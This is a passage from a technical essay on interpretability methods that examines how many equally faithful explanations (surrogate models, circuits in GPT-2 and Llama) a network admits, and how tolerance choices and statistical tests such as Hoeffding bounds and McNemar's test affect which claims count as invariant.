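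They used SHAP to measure each input's importance at the point where all four inputs equal π/2. SHAP splits the difference between a prediction and the average prediction into a contribution from each input. The four networks that agreed gave x₂ more importance than x₁, and the one that disagreed did the reverse. We can calculate the exact SHAP values because the cosine term equals −4 cos(2x₁) − 4 cos(2x₂), which separates the effects of x₁ and x₂. These values are about 4.54 for both x₁ and x₂, 2.36 for x₃ and zero for x₄.

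The dissenter had the second-lowest error, 0.512. Any tolerance below 0.042, or about 9% of the best error, excludes it and the three networks with higher errors, leaving only the best one. At a tolerance of 5%, the false claim "x₂ matters more than x₁" is therefore an invariant, and so is the sign of any contribution the best network assigns to x₄, an input with no effect.

A tolerance of 10% includes the network that disagrees about x₁ and x₂, so the claim about them no longer holds across the set. With all five networks in the set, there is also no agreement on the sign of x₄. The networks still agree that x₁, x₂ and x₃ all contribute positively and that x₁ and x₂ each matter more than x₃, and these claims all match the exact values.

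These networks imitated labels rather than another network, but this makes little difference here. Label noise adds only about 0.01 to the squared error, and the best network's squared error was 0.22, so almost all of the error comes from failing to match the formula, which can stand in for the target network.

### How much the best circuit changes

Accidents are more likely with circuits, because finding one involves several noisy steps. A common family of methods scores each connection by how much the output changes when the connection carries its value from an altered input, averages the scores over a dataset, and keeps the highest-scoring connections. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that the scores vary a lot between inputs. In the language model GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score was often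 about half its mean. With a faster approximation based on gradients, it often exceeded the mean.

They then tested how much this affects the circuit. They made 100 datasets by resampling the original inputs with replacement and ran the whole discovery procedure on each. Separately, they generated new datasets for the same tasks and paraphrased the prompts. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one.

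| Task | Model | Error, resampled inputs | Overlap, resampled inputs | Overlap, new datasets | Overlap, paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Choosing a later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
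| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |

The average overlap was 0.561 with resampled inputs, 0.790 with new datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. On the five rows that include all three tests, the averages were 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, in the same order. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8, and only one of the eight rows meets this standard.

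Some of these rows are weak evidence about equally faithful circuits. A circuit that disagrees with the network on 66% of inputs is not faithful by any ordinary standard. The same model and task gave an error of 0.15 on new datasets. Resampling alone seems unlikely to explain the gap, so the two tests probably also differed in some other way, such as circuit size. The first two rows and the GPT-2 row for the indirect object task are better evidence, because their errors are lower and the circuits still change.

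The same study also varied the discovery method while keeping the data fixed. On the task of choosing a later year, seven versions of the method gave seven circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The best had 28 connections and an error of 0.19. Five others had errors of 0.20, and the last had an error of 0.41. A tolerance well below 0.01 would include only the best circuit, so all 28 of its connections would be invariants. A tolerance just above 0.01 would also include the five others. One of them has ten connections, and its reported overlap of 0.086 with the best circuit means they share three, so at least 25 of the 28 invariants would disappear.

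The best circuit's lead of 0.01 is also too small to justify excluding the others, because the circuit error had a standard deviation of about 0.024 when the researchers resampled the inputs for this model and task. If an error of 0.20 counts as faithful, the two circuits that share three connections are both faithful but overlap little, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* calls strong non-uniqueness.

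A circuit's connections can change without the computation changing, as with the interchangeable circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The paper gave five Pythia models a copying task, using words from four frequency bands and a mixed control group, and extracted three circuits for each combination of model and word group. The circuits for rare words were larger and contained connections that the circuits for common words lacked. Someone who extracted only one circuit per band might conclude that the network has a special mechanism for rare words.

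However, the connections specific to one band also improved performance on the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The paper's explanation is that the search removes connections one at a time, and when several are interchangeable, small differences in the inputs decide which one it keeps. To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the paper also applied them to small networks trained to follow two different rules, and there they did find different circuits.

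### Leaving out unstable components

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) deal with this instability by leaving out components whose membership depends on a few examples. They run an existing discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the dataset, dropping each example with a fixed probability. They certify a component as in the circuit if it appears in more than a set share of the runs, such as 95%, and as out if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise they abstain and omit the component from the final circuit.

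This guarantees that a component found in nearly every run will still appear in most runs if one image in the dataset is replaced. Suppose each run drops each image with probability 0.6. About 60% of the runs would have dropped the replaced image anyway, so the replacement can affect only the other 40%. A component that appeared in 95% of the runs must still appear in at least 55%. Two replacements could affect 64% of the runs and remove the majority, so the guarantee covers only one.

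Anani and colleagues state that the certified decision stays the same after such an edit, but their proof shows only that the component keeps its majority. If a component fell from 95% to 55%, it would no longer pass the 95% threshold, and the method would abstain on it.

Larger guarantees require dropping more data. For GPT-2 small, the method certifies circuits against up to 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts by dropping each prompt with probability 0.99, which leaves one prompt per run on average. Heavy dropping works badly on small image datasets. At the larger guarantees tested, the method abstained on 50–75% of components with 50 images per class, compared with fewer than 30% with 500.

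Abstaining makes circuits smaller and more repeatable. On three language tasks, the certified and uncertified circuits both answered every ordinary test prompt correctly, but the certified ones had 38% to 75% fewer connections. Repeating the certification with 40 random seeds on image classes produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.973. That figure only measures the effect of choosing different random subsets of the same images, so it isn't comparable with the overlaps in the table. A simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs gave less accurate circuits than certification on all five image datasets, so the strict threshold improves accuracy beyond what averaging over many runs achieves.

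The image results are weaker evidence of faithfulness. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the certified circuits were right 95% of the time, the uncertified circuits 83% and the whole network 78%. If a circuit is right on 95% of images and the network on 78%, the two must disagree on at least 17% of them. Each circuit was also tested only on images of the class it was meant to recognise, so a crocodile circuit could score 100% by always answering "crocodile".

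Certification also doesn't remove accidents of the fitting method, because it varies only the data. If two components do the same job and the discovery method always keeps the first, certification marks the first as in the circuit and the second as out. If the method switches between them from run to run, certification abstains on both, and the final circuit may lack a function it needs. In both cases, certification fails to report the invariant that every faithful circuit contains at least one of the two.

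### A small set and a poorly explored set

A handful of surrogates may agree for two reasons. The Rashomon set may be small because few members of the class meet the ceiling, or it may be large but the analyst has found only a few of its members. A wider tolerance helps only with the first problem, because it can't turn up surrogates that the search never visits. Finding those takes more searching, which can't admit a surrogate that the ceiling excludes.

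For some simple model classes, the analyst can rule out poor exploration by enumerating the whole set. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists sparse decision trees, sparse additive models and sparse scoring systems as examples. For neural networks, analysts have to search or sample. According to *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026), they most often retrain from different random starting weights and discard the models that miss the cut-off.

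A few training runs can easily miss a dissenter. If each run has a 20% chance of producing one, the probability that five runs produce none is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Getting this probability below 5% takes 14 runs, or 299 if the chance per run is 1%. If the training procedure never produces a dissenter, more runs won't reveal one, even if the class contains it.

Agreement also depends on what the analyst varies between runs. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) trained 50 models for each combination of medical imaging dataset and architecture, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. The other layers started from the same pretrained values, so any agreement among the 50 models could come from that shared start.

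Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, compared sources of randomness by training pools of 100 networks. Within each pool, they varied only the starting weights, the order of the data or dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks within the tolerance, but their predictions disagreed more. Varying the data order or dropout tended to give larger, more consistent sets. An analyst who only shuffled the data could therefore collect dozens of good models and greatly overestimate how much good models agree. The study compared networks with similar accuracy on labels, but the same problem can arise whenever an analyst finds surrogates by repeated training.

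It is more efficient to look for disagreement on purpose. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) describes adversarial weight perturbation, which changes a model's weights to alter its predictions while keeping the loss within the limit. To test a particular claim, the analyst can search directly for the most faithful surrogate that violates it. Laberge and colleagues solve this search problem exactly for linear and kernel models. For a circuit, the analyst can remove a component and rerun the search, or penalise overlap with circuits already found.

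Any violating surrogate found this way puts an upper limit on the claim's critical tolerance. If its loss is within the ceiling, the set was poorly explored and the claim was never an invariant. If its loss is just above the ceiling, the claim is an invariant but depends on a narrow choice of tolerance. If the search finds no violating surrogate, confidence in the claim depends on how thorough the search was.

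### Perfect faithfulness still allows many explanations

Accepting only surrogates that match the network perfectly can still leave many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in a small exclusive-or network as a separate network and found 85 with zero error.

They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates. A reading assigns a gate to each neuron, and it is valid if every neuron's activity always matches its gate's output. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps, even when they changed the neurons' values. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

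Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the researchers skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network's components. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they could enumerate circuits only in the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid ones.

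Imperfect training does not explain these numbers. Training the networks to a much lower loss slightly reduced the number of matching algorithms, but not the number of circuits. Training networks of the same size on several logic gates at once had a larger effect. The number of explanations per gate fell as the researchers added gates, up to about four, though multiple explanations remained even with six. We would expect this decline if spare capacity causes much of the ambiguity, and it is a reason for caution about applying the counts to networks that do many things.

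So many circuits have zero error partly because the loss measures only whether the circuit and the network give the same true-or-false answer. A loss that compared exact output values would exclude many of these circuits, but it might leave only the whole network.

No loss based on outputs can choose between readings of the same circuit, because the outputs are identical. For one circuit in another exclusive-or network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 valid readings. In 12 of them, the first of two neurons computes NAND (true unless both inputs are true) and the second computes NOR (true only if both are false). In the other 12, the roles are reversed. Both assignments work because each neuron's activity is low when both inputs are true, middling when one is, and high when neither is. The neuron computes NAND if we count the middle level as true and NOR if we count it as false. An analyst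 who stopped at the first valid reading would report that the first neuron computes NAND. All 24 readings support only the weaker claim that one of the two neurons computes NAND and the other computes NOR.

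## Agreement that is empty or trivial when the tolerance is too loose

If the tolerance is too loose, there may be no statement of the kind the analyst asked about that is true of every admitted surrogate. Or there may be some, but only because they are true of almost any member of the class, including surrogates that behave nothing like the target network. These statements are trivial invariants.

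The six loan trees can show both empty and trivial agreement. At the additive ceiling of 0.054, the five admitted trees have no input in common. The weaker statement "the tree uses income or debt" is true of all five, and it is informative because it is false of tree F, which uses only region and has a loss of 0.060. If the ceiling rises to 0.060, tree F enters the set and this statement fails too. If the complexity budget limits every tree to three inputs, "the tree uses at most three inputs" is true at any tolerance and for any network, so we learn nothing about this network from it.

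Laberge and colleagues warn that with a high enough tolerance, their method would abstain from every statement, leaving the agreement empty. Trivial agreement is easier to miss, because the analyst still ends up with a list of agreed statements.

### Testing a statement on random surrogates

To test whether an invariant is trivial, the analyst can draw members of the class at random, or collect some that fail to meet the ceiling, and count how many satisfy the statement. If they all do, it is trivial. If a share p of them do, then n independent random surrogates would all satisfy it with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.9, five surrogates would all satisfy it by chance 59% of the time, and twenty would 12% of the time. With p = 0.5, the chance for twenty is about one in a million. Surrogates found by the same method are rarely independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than these figures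 suggest.

The random surrogates should be as large as the admitted ones, because size alone can determine whether some statements are true of a surrogate. A random circuit also needs a path from input to output. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) builds random circuits by taking random walks through the network from input to output and combining the paths until the circuit has the required number of edges.

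One test of published circuits compared their faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits at each size. The circuit for the indirect object task, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", was significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% of the size of the whole model. Random circuits of the same size as a candidate are therefore a reasonable sample of unfaithful members, and the analyst can check whether any statement holds for them.

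Another option is to randomise the network instead of the surrogate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which a dead salmon was shown photographs of people in a brain scanner, and some of its brain regions seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper proposes running an interpretability method on the trained network and on B copies with randomised weights. If b of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1). With 100 copies, the result is significant at the 5% level only if at most four score at least as well as the trained network.

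The paper applied this test to BERT, a language model, by training a simple classifier on the activations of each layer to predict whether a film review was positive. The classifiers did much better than guessing on every layer, but they did not do significantly better on any layer than classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies. Sentiment can therefore be read from every layer of the trained network, but this is little evidence of what the network learned. When the classifiers predicted parts of speech instead, those trained on the middle layers did do better than those trained on the randomised copies. The other layers may still contain this information, because the representations of individual words that enter the network already contain much of it.

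Comparison with random surrogates tests whether a statement depends on the surrogates being faithful to the network, and comparison with randomised networks tests whether it depends on what the network learned. A statement can pass the first test and fail the second, because a randomised network also computes some function and has circuits faithful to it.

### Race and age in the COMPAS surrogates

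In the COMPAS study by Laberge and colleagues, a tolerance removed one claim but left another that is not trivial. The best surrogate predicted a risk score of 4.9 for the younger, Black defendant and 2.5 for the older, white one. The researchers used integrated gradients to divide this 2.4-point gap among the features. This method moves in a straight line from one defendant's features to the other's and adds up how much each feature changes the output.

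The admitted surrogates had a loss of up to 1.02 times the minimum, which was about 4.19, so the ceiling was about 4.27. Both figures include a penalty for complexity. If we ignore the penalty, the typical error at the ceiling is only about 1% higher than at the minimum, or 0.02 points on a ten-point scale. Even with this small increase, the surrogates no longer agreed on the sign of race's contribution, though age's contribution stayed positive and ranked first. The results were the same with two different kinds of kernel.

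We can check the sign claim about age without drawing random surrogates. Reversing the sign of a surrogate's output gives another surrogate in the class and reverses the sign of every contribution. So for each surrogate in which age contributes positively, there is another in which it contributes negatively. No claim about the sign of a contribution can be true of the whole class, so the agreement about age must come from the faithfulness requirement.

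Some of the claims about ranking are trivial, though. Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's effect by the difference in that feature's value between the two defendants, so a feature with the same value for both gets a contribution of exactly zero from every surrogate, however unfaithful. The claim that such a feature matters no more than age is automatically true. Laberge and colleagues list four features on which the defendants differ: race, age, prior offences and the type of charge. The claim that age matters most is informative only when it compares age with other features on which the defendants differ.

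Laberge and colleagues chose a tolerance of 2% to show that good surrogates can disagree about race. They did not search over other values here, so the study does not identify the tolerance at which agreement becomes useless.

Claims that a feature does *not* matter need particular care, because a surrogate that ignores its inputs makes all of them true. In another experiment, Laberge and colleagues used random forests to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. For one woman who earned more than that, the forests gave probabilities between about 4% and 20%. Gender contributed almost nothing in any admitted forest, and Laberge and colleagues suggest that a company could use a result like this in court. Training forests on shuffled labels first would be a useful check. If gender contributed just as little in those, the agreement might only reflect how forests treat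 a feature with two values.

### Twenty circuits for one task

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched for circuits in GPT-2 that perform the indirect object task when all other edges are set to zero. It ran the search 20 times from different random starting points. The circuits averaged 987 edges, about 3% of the network's total, and 99.95% accuracy. The worst scored 99.7%. The full network gets every prompt right, so on this task a circuit's error rate is also its rate of disagreement with the network.

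Only 20 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, out of 6,560 that appeared in at least one. Repeating the search with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits reduced the number of shared edges to 11, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one circuit. Average accuracy was still 99.59%, and the worst circuit scored 98.8%. The pattern was similar across nine benchmark tasks, with 17 to 50 shared edges without the penalty and 9 to 37 with it.

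The shared core shrank because the search found more circuits, and each new circuit can remove edges from the core but cannot add any. A tolerance that is too loose can have a similar effect, but here the tolerance hardly changed, and all 40 circuits for the indirect object task are within 1.2 percentage points of the full network. An edge that belongs to 90% of faithful circuits has only a 12% chance of appearing in all of 20 independently drawn ones. The core of a sample is therefore an upper limit on the edges that all equally faithful circuits share. In this case the limit is 11 edges, and further searching could reduce it.

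A core of 20 edges is small but far larger than chance would produce. If each circuit were a random selection of 987 edges, the expected number of edges common to all 20 circuits would be about 10⁻²⁶, and the union would contain about 15,000 edges instead of 6,560. But random selection is a weak baseline, because some edges may be necessary for almost anything GPT-2 does. For example, one edge in the core of 11 connects the input to the first MLP. The analyst could compare the core with circuits for other tasks to find out which shared edges have to do with indirect objects.

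Chance overlap matters more for claims about components than for claims about edges. In one pair of circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, the edge overlap was 4.1%. The paper describes this as close to chance, though random circuits of those sizes would overlap by about 1.9%. The component overlap was 64.2%, but the two circuits contained 67.7% and 73.0% of the network's components, and random selections that large would overlap by about 54%. Most of the agreement about components is therefore what we would expect from the number of components in each circuit.

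### Three edges that are not individually necessary

The core of 11 edges has an accuracy of over 90% when it runs alone. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched the core's subsets and found a circuit of three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%. It is a single path from the input to the first MLP, then to an attention head in one of the last layers, then to the output. An analyst with a tolerance of 13.3 percentage points or more would have to admit this circuit. The admitted circuits could then have at most three edges in common.

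The paper also removed these edges from the full network:

| Edges removed from the full network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The single-removal test shows that none of the three edges belongs to every faithful circuit once the tolerance reaches 0.2 percentage points, provided there is no size limit. The large drop after a second removal is surprising because the edges form one path, and removing any of them already blocks it. The extra damage must come through other routes that involve the same components.

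The drop suggests that every faithful circuit might include at least one of these three edges at a much wider tolerance. The table cannot confirm this, because adding edges can make a circuit worse here. Removing the three edges from the circuits the paper had already found left them with an average accuracy of 52.3%. The full network without the three edges contains all of those reduced circuits, but it scored only 31.2%.

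A direct search gives better evidence. With all three edges banned, the method found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. As far as this search shows, the claim about the group holds up to a tolerance of about 20 percentage points, roughly 100 times the tolerance at which the claims about single edges fail.

The claim also depends on the prompts. The task mixes two templates, called ABBA and BABA after the order in which the names appear. The correct answer is the first name in ABBA prompts, such as the one about Mary and John, and the second name in BABA prompts. Separate searches for each template, with the three edges still banned, found accurate circuits that used less than 3.5% of the edges. The paper concludes that the three edges seem indispensable only when researchers treat the two templates as one task.

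This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each template alone is an easier task. A circuit that always chose the first name would get every ABBA prompt right without identifying the indirect object, but it would be right only half the time on an even mixture of templates. The experiment shows that the invariant disappears when the input distribution is narrower, not that GPT-2 can identify indirect objects in general without these edges.

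### Matching the full output or only the answer

A coarse loss can have the same effect as a loose tolerance, because circuits with different outputs can count as equally faithful. The accuracy score above, for example, depends only on which of two names gets the higher probability. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* compared two objectives using another discovery method, Edge Pruning. One rewarded circuits for giving the correct task answer, and the other for matching the network's probabilities over its whole vocabulary. The second task in the table is to predict the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

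| Task | What circuits had to match | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one | Lowest overlap of any pair | Average edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Task answer | 35 | 644 | 0.064 | 320 | 98.65% |
| Indirect object | Full output | 226 | 787 | 0.340 | 499 | 96.95% |
| Docstring | Task answer | 329 | 3,241 | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.75% |
| Docstring | Full output | 1,570 | 5,512 | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.25% |

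Circuits that had to match the full output overlapped much more. They were also larger, but size does not explain the difference, because random circuits of these sizes would overlap by less than 0.06 on either task.

The paper treats the extra agreement as misleading and suggests that matching the whole vocabulary forces circuits to keep edges that shape the output in general but have little to do with the task. The accuracy figures are consistent with this, especially on the docstring task, where the circuits that matched the full output were less accurate. Which loss is better depends on what the surrogate is supposed to explain. The edges shared under the stricter loss are relevant to the network's whole output on these prompts, but many of them may be irrelevant to the choice between two names.

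The way researchers run a circuit can also make the test too lenient. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares an edge-level test, which keeps only the edges in the circuit, with a source-level test of the same circuit, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component that sends at least one edge in the circuit. The source-level test raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Even a strict tolerance on a source-level score could therefore admit circuits whose own edges cannot do the task, and any agreement about those edges would be agreement among unfaithful circuits.

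### When an acceptance rule admits circuits that guess

Both failures occur in *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), which asks whether two competent analysts would report the same thing about the same network. The European Union's AI Act motivates the study because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work.

Mahale studied the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as the discovery method, how to replace removed parts, the evaluation metric and the random seed. Every option came from published software. One of the discovery methods did not run, which left 15,840 combinations. Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main experiment.

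An acceptance rule chose the size of each circuit, using a threshold defined relative to the metric, and discarded the combination if no circuit passed. It discarded 52.3% of combinations overall, but the rate varied widely by metric. The rate was 77.9% for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone, and only 0.3% for comprehensiveness, which measures how much worse the network performs without the circuit. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for about half of the 7,561 remaining combinations, although it was only one of four metrics.

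A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how widely the circuit spreads across the network (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is the probability that two different combinations give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where N is the number of combinations, n is the number that gave a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the combinations, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. No statement about the dominant layers held for all of them.

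Standardising the metric lowered the flip rate to 59.4%, more than standardising any other single choice did. Comparing only circuits of the same size lowered it to 27.5%. Mahale also calculated the flip rate for random circuits of each size.

| Edges in circuit | Combinations | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.454 | 0.733 |
| 20 | 489 | 0.338 | 0.662 |
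| 50 | 519 | 0.464 | 0.731 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.579 | 0.658 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.512 | 0.637 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.426 | 0.142 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.513 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.571 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

The discovered circuits agree completely at 5,000 edges and above, but this agreement is trivial because random circuits of that size also agree completely. A random selection of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 attention heads and MLPs in the network, so the program can produce only one statement about any such selection.

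The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 3,107 combinations, and 87% of those were these large circuits. All 2,692 combinations with at least 5,000 edges must have given it, because no other statement occurred that often.

The random circuits also show that the discovered ones contain some information. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate was 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. With all sizes pooled, the order reverses, to 73.2% and 67.7%, because the large random circuits all give the same statement. The same-size averages still include the sizes at which all circuits agree trivially. Without the circuits of 5,000 or more edges, they rise to about 45% and 70%. Nearly nine-tenths of the remaining pairs are between circuits of only ten edges, so this result is mostly about very small circuits.

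Those very small circuits are not faithful. Accuracy ranged from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest, and guessing between two names gives 50%. The acceptance rule therefore admitted many circuits that could not do the task. Their disagreement matters for Mahale's question because an analyst using these settings could have reported any of them, but it is much weaker evidence about whether equally faithful circuits disagree.

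The same problem affects Mahale's reply to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which found that circuits with different edges were interchangeable. Mahale used Cohen's kappa to measure whether circuits were right on the same prompts. Kappa is 0 when circuits agree no more than their accuracies would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Overall kappa was 0.015, so Mahale concludes that the circuits do not share one mechanism. But circuits that guess would give a kappa near zero even if the faithful ones worked the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the circuits for the larger models recovered 79% to 99% of the network's accuracy. Kappa was also below 0.05 among Mahale's largest circuits, which is harder to dismiss, though circuits that are right 95% of the time make few errors to compare. A fairer test would compare only circuits of the same size that exceed a set accuracy.

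## Setting the tolerance from validation error

An analyst can set the tolerance from sampling error instead of choosing it by hand. Losses measured on a finite sample differ from the true losses, so a surrogate that scores slightly worse than the best one may be just as faithful. The analyst therefore admits every surrogate they cannot show, from the sample, to be worse than the best.

A rule like this can exclude a surrogate that belongs in the set, and any claim that only that surrogate violates then becomes a false invariant. It can also admit a surrogate that is too unfaithful, which may violate a true invariant, which would then be lost from the results.

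Suppose the losses given earlier for the six loan trees are their true losses, the ceiling is 0.054, and the analyst measures each loss on 500 applications. Tree E, with a true loss of 0.045, belongs in the set and is the only member that does not use income. About 14% of the time, its measured loss is above the ceiling, and the analyst wrongly concludes that every faithful tree uses income. Tree F has a true loss of 0.060 and does not belong in the set, but about a third of the time its measured loss is below the ceiling, and the analyst wrongly rejects the claim that every faithful tree uses income or debt.

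For an analyst who follows the cautious rule, wrongly excluding a surrogate is worse than wrongly admitting one, because a wrong exclusion can lead to false beliefs, while a wrong admission only leads the analyst to hold fewer beliefs. Most methods therefore widen the tolerance until true members rarely drop out, which also lets in some poor surrogates.

### How much to widen the tolerance

Fisher and colleagues calculate a safe amount. Let D be the loss of surrogate g on an input minus the loss of the reference r on the same input, and suppose D always lies between −B and B. If each loss is either 0 or 1, then B is 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent bounded values, implies that the sample average of D exceeds its true average by more than t with probability at most exp(−nt²/2B²). Setting this equal to δ/2 and solving for t gives

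t = 2B √( log(2/δ) / 2n ).

A surrogate whose true excess loss is at most ε therefore has a measured excess of at most ε + t with probability at least 1 − δ/2. With B = 1 and δ = 0.05, t is about 0.027 for 10,000 inputs and 0.0027 for 1,000,000. For the 500 loan applications, t is about 0.12, four times the tolerance of 0.03.

The δ/2 appears because the guarantee depends on two surrogates. For any numerical property of a surrogate, such as its prediction for one applicant, the true Rashomon set contains one surrogate with the lowest value and one with the highest. The sample doesn't affect which two these are. If both are in the widened set, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ, the range over the widened set covers the whole true range. The size of the class doesn't matter, because only these two surrogates have to be in the widened set. So if an invariant holds for every surrogate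 in the widened set, it also holds for every surrogate in the true set, with at least 95% confidence.

This guarantee covers one property at a time. To cover 1,000 properties together, the analyst can divide δ by 1,000, which raises t from 0.027 to 0.046 with 10,000 inputs. The analyst must also fix the reference in advance, search the whole widened set, and choose a property that can be determined exactly from the surrogate itself, such as whether a tree uses income. The guarantee doesn't cover how much the tree's accuracy depends on income, because a sample gives only an estimate of that. Fisher and colleagues add a further allowance for this estimation error.

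To guard against wrong admissions, they narrow the tolerance instead. If a claim fails somewhere in the narrowed set, it very probably fails in the true set too. The narrowing has to be larger than the widening because the analyst finds the violating surrogate by searching the sample, and in a large class some poor surrogates will look good by chance. For the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets of 1,000 components, their formula narrows the tolerance by about 0.37 with 10,000 inputs, which is too much for the formula to be useful. It is much more efficient to retest the violating surrogate on fresh inputs, which played no part in the search.

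Fisher and colleagues consider the intervals from these bounds too wide to be practical. They use the theory to justify their estimates, and in applications they measure uncertainty by resampling the data.

The formula adds an allowance to ε, which has to be chosen separately. Setting ε to zero makes the allowance the whole tolerance and admits only surrogates that might tie with the best.

### Testing surrogates on the same inputs

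Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which D often takes extreme values. Two good surrogates usually agree on most inputs, so D is mostly zero and its average varies much less than in that worst case.

Suppose an analyst runs two circuits, P and Q, on the same 10,000 prompts. P disagrees with the network on 200 of them and Q on 240. Analysts commonly compute a separate confidence interval for each error rate and treat the circuits as equally faithful if the intervals overlap. The 95% intervals here are about 1.7% to 2.3% for P and 2.1% to 2.7% for Q. They overlap, so the analyst treats the two circuits as equally faithful.

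Now suppose that both circuits are wrong on the same 180 prompts, P alone is wrong on another 20, and Q alone is wrong on another 60. If the circuits were equally faithful, the 80 prompts that only one of them gets wrong would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 60 to 20 would happen about once in 100,000 times. McNemar's test, which uses only these 80 prompts, therefore excludes Q.

Requiring the intervals not to overlap is also stricter than an ordinary 5% test. When two intervals of similar width just touch, the error rates are about 2.8 standard errors of the difference apart, while the test requires only 1.96. The table shows the smallest gap in error rate that leads to exclusion when the best circuit has an error rate of 2%.

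| Method | 10,000 inputs | 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding bound | 0.027 | 0.0027 |
| Separate 95% intervals | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| Paired test, exactly one circuit wrong on 0.8% of inputs | 0.0018 | 0.00018 |

A paired test sets no single ceiling on the loss. A third circuit might also be wrong on 240 prompts but share only five of them with P. The split is then 235 to 195, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance more than 5% of the time, so this circuit stays in the set although its loss is the same as Q's. Paired tests are less likely to exclude surrogates whose mistakes differ from the reference's, which helps to keep dissenters but also keeps some poor surrogates just because they are different. With the data and the reference fixed, the sets are still nested, because requiring stronger evidence to exclude a surrogate can only add members. The significance level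 therefore takes over the role of ε.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* used both kinds of test on its pools of 50 medical imaging models. The paper compared accuracy on labels, but the same tests work for fidelity. Across 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, separate intervals excluded only two of the 1,000 models. The tolerances depended heavily on the amount of data. For one architecture tested on 8,825 abdominal CT images, the best model had an error rate of 4.0%, and the cut-off was 4.9%. For another tested on 156 breast ultrasound images, the best error rate was 9.6% and the cut-off was 21.8%.

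McNemar's test on the test images was much stricter than the intervals. Averaged over all 20 combinations, it left 56% of the other models indistinguishable from the best. In the abdominal CT pool for the ConvNeXt architecture, where the intervals had excluded their only two models, it left six of the other 49 (12.2%).

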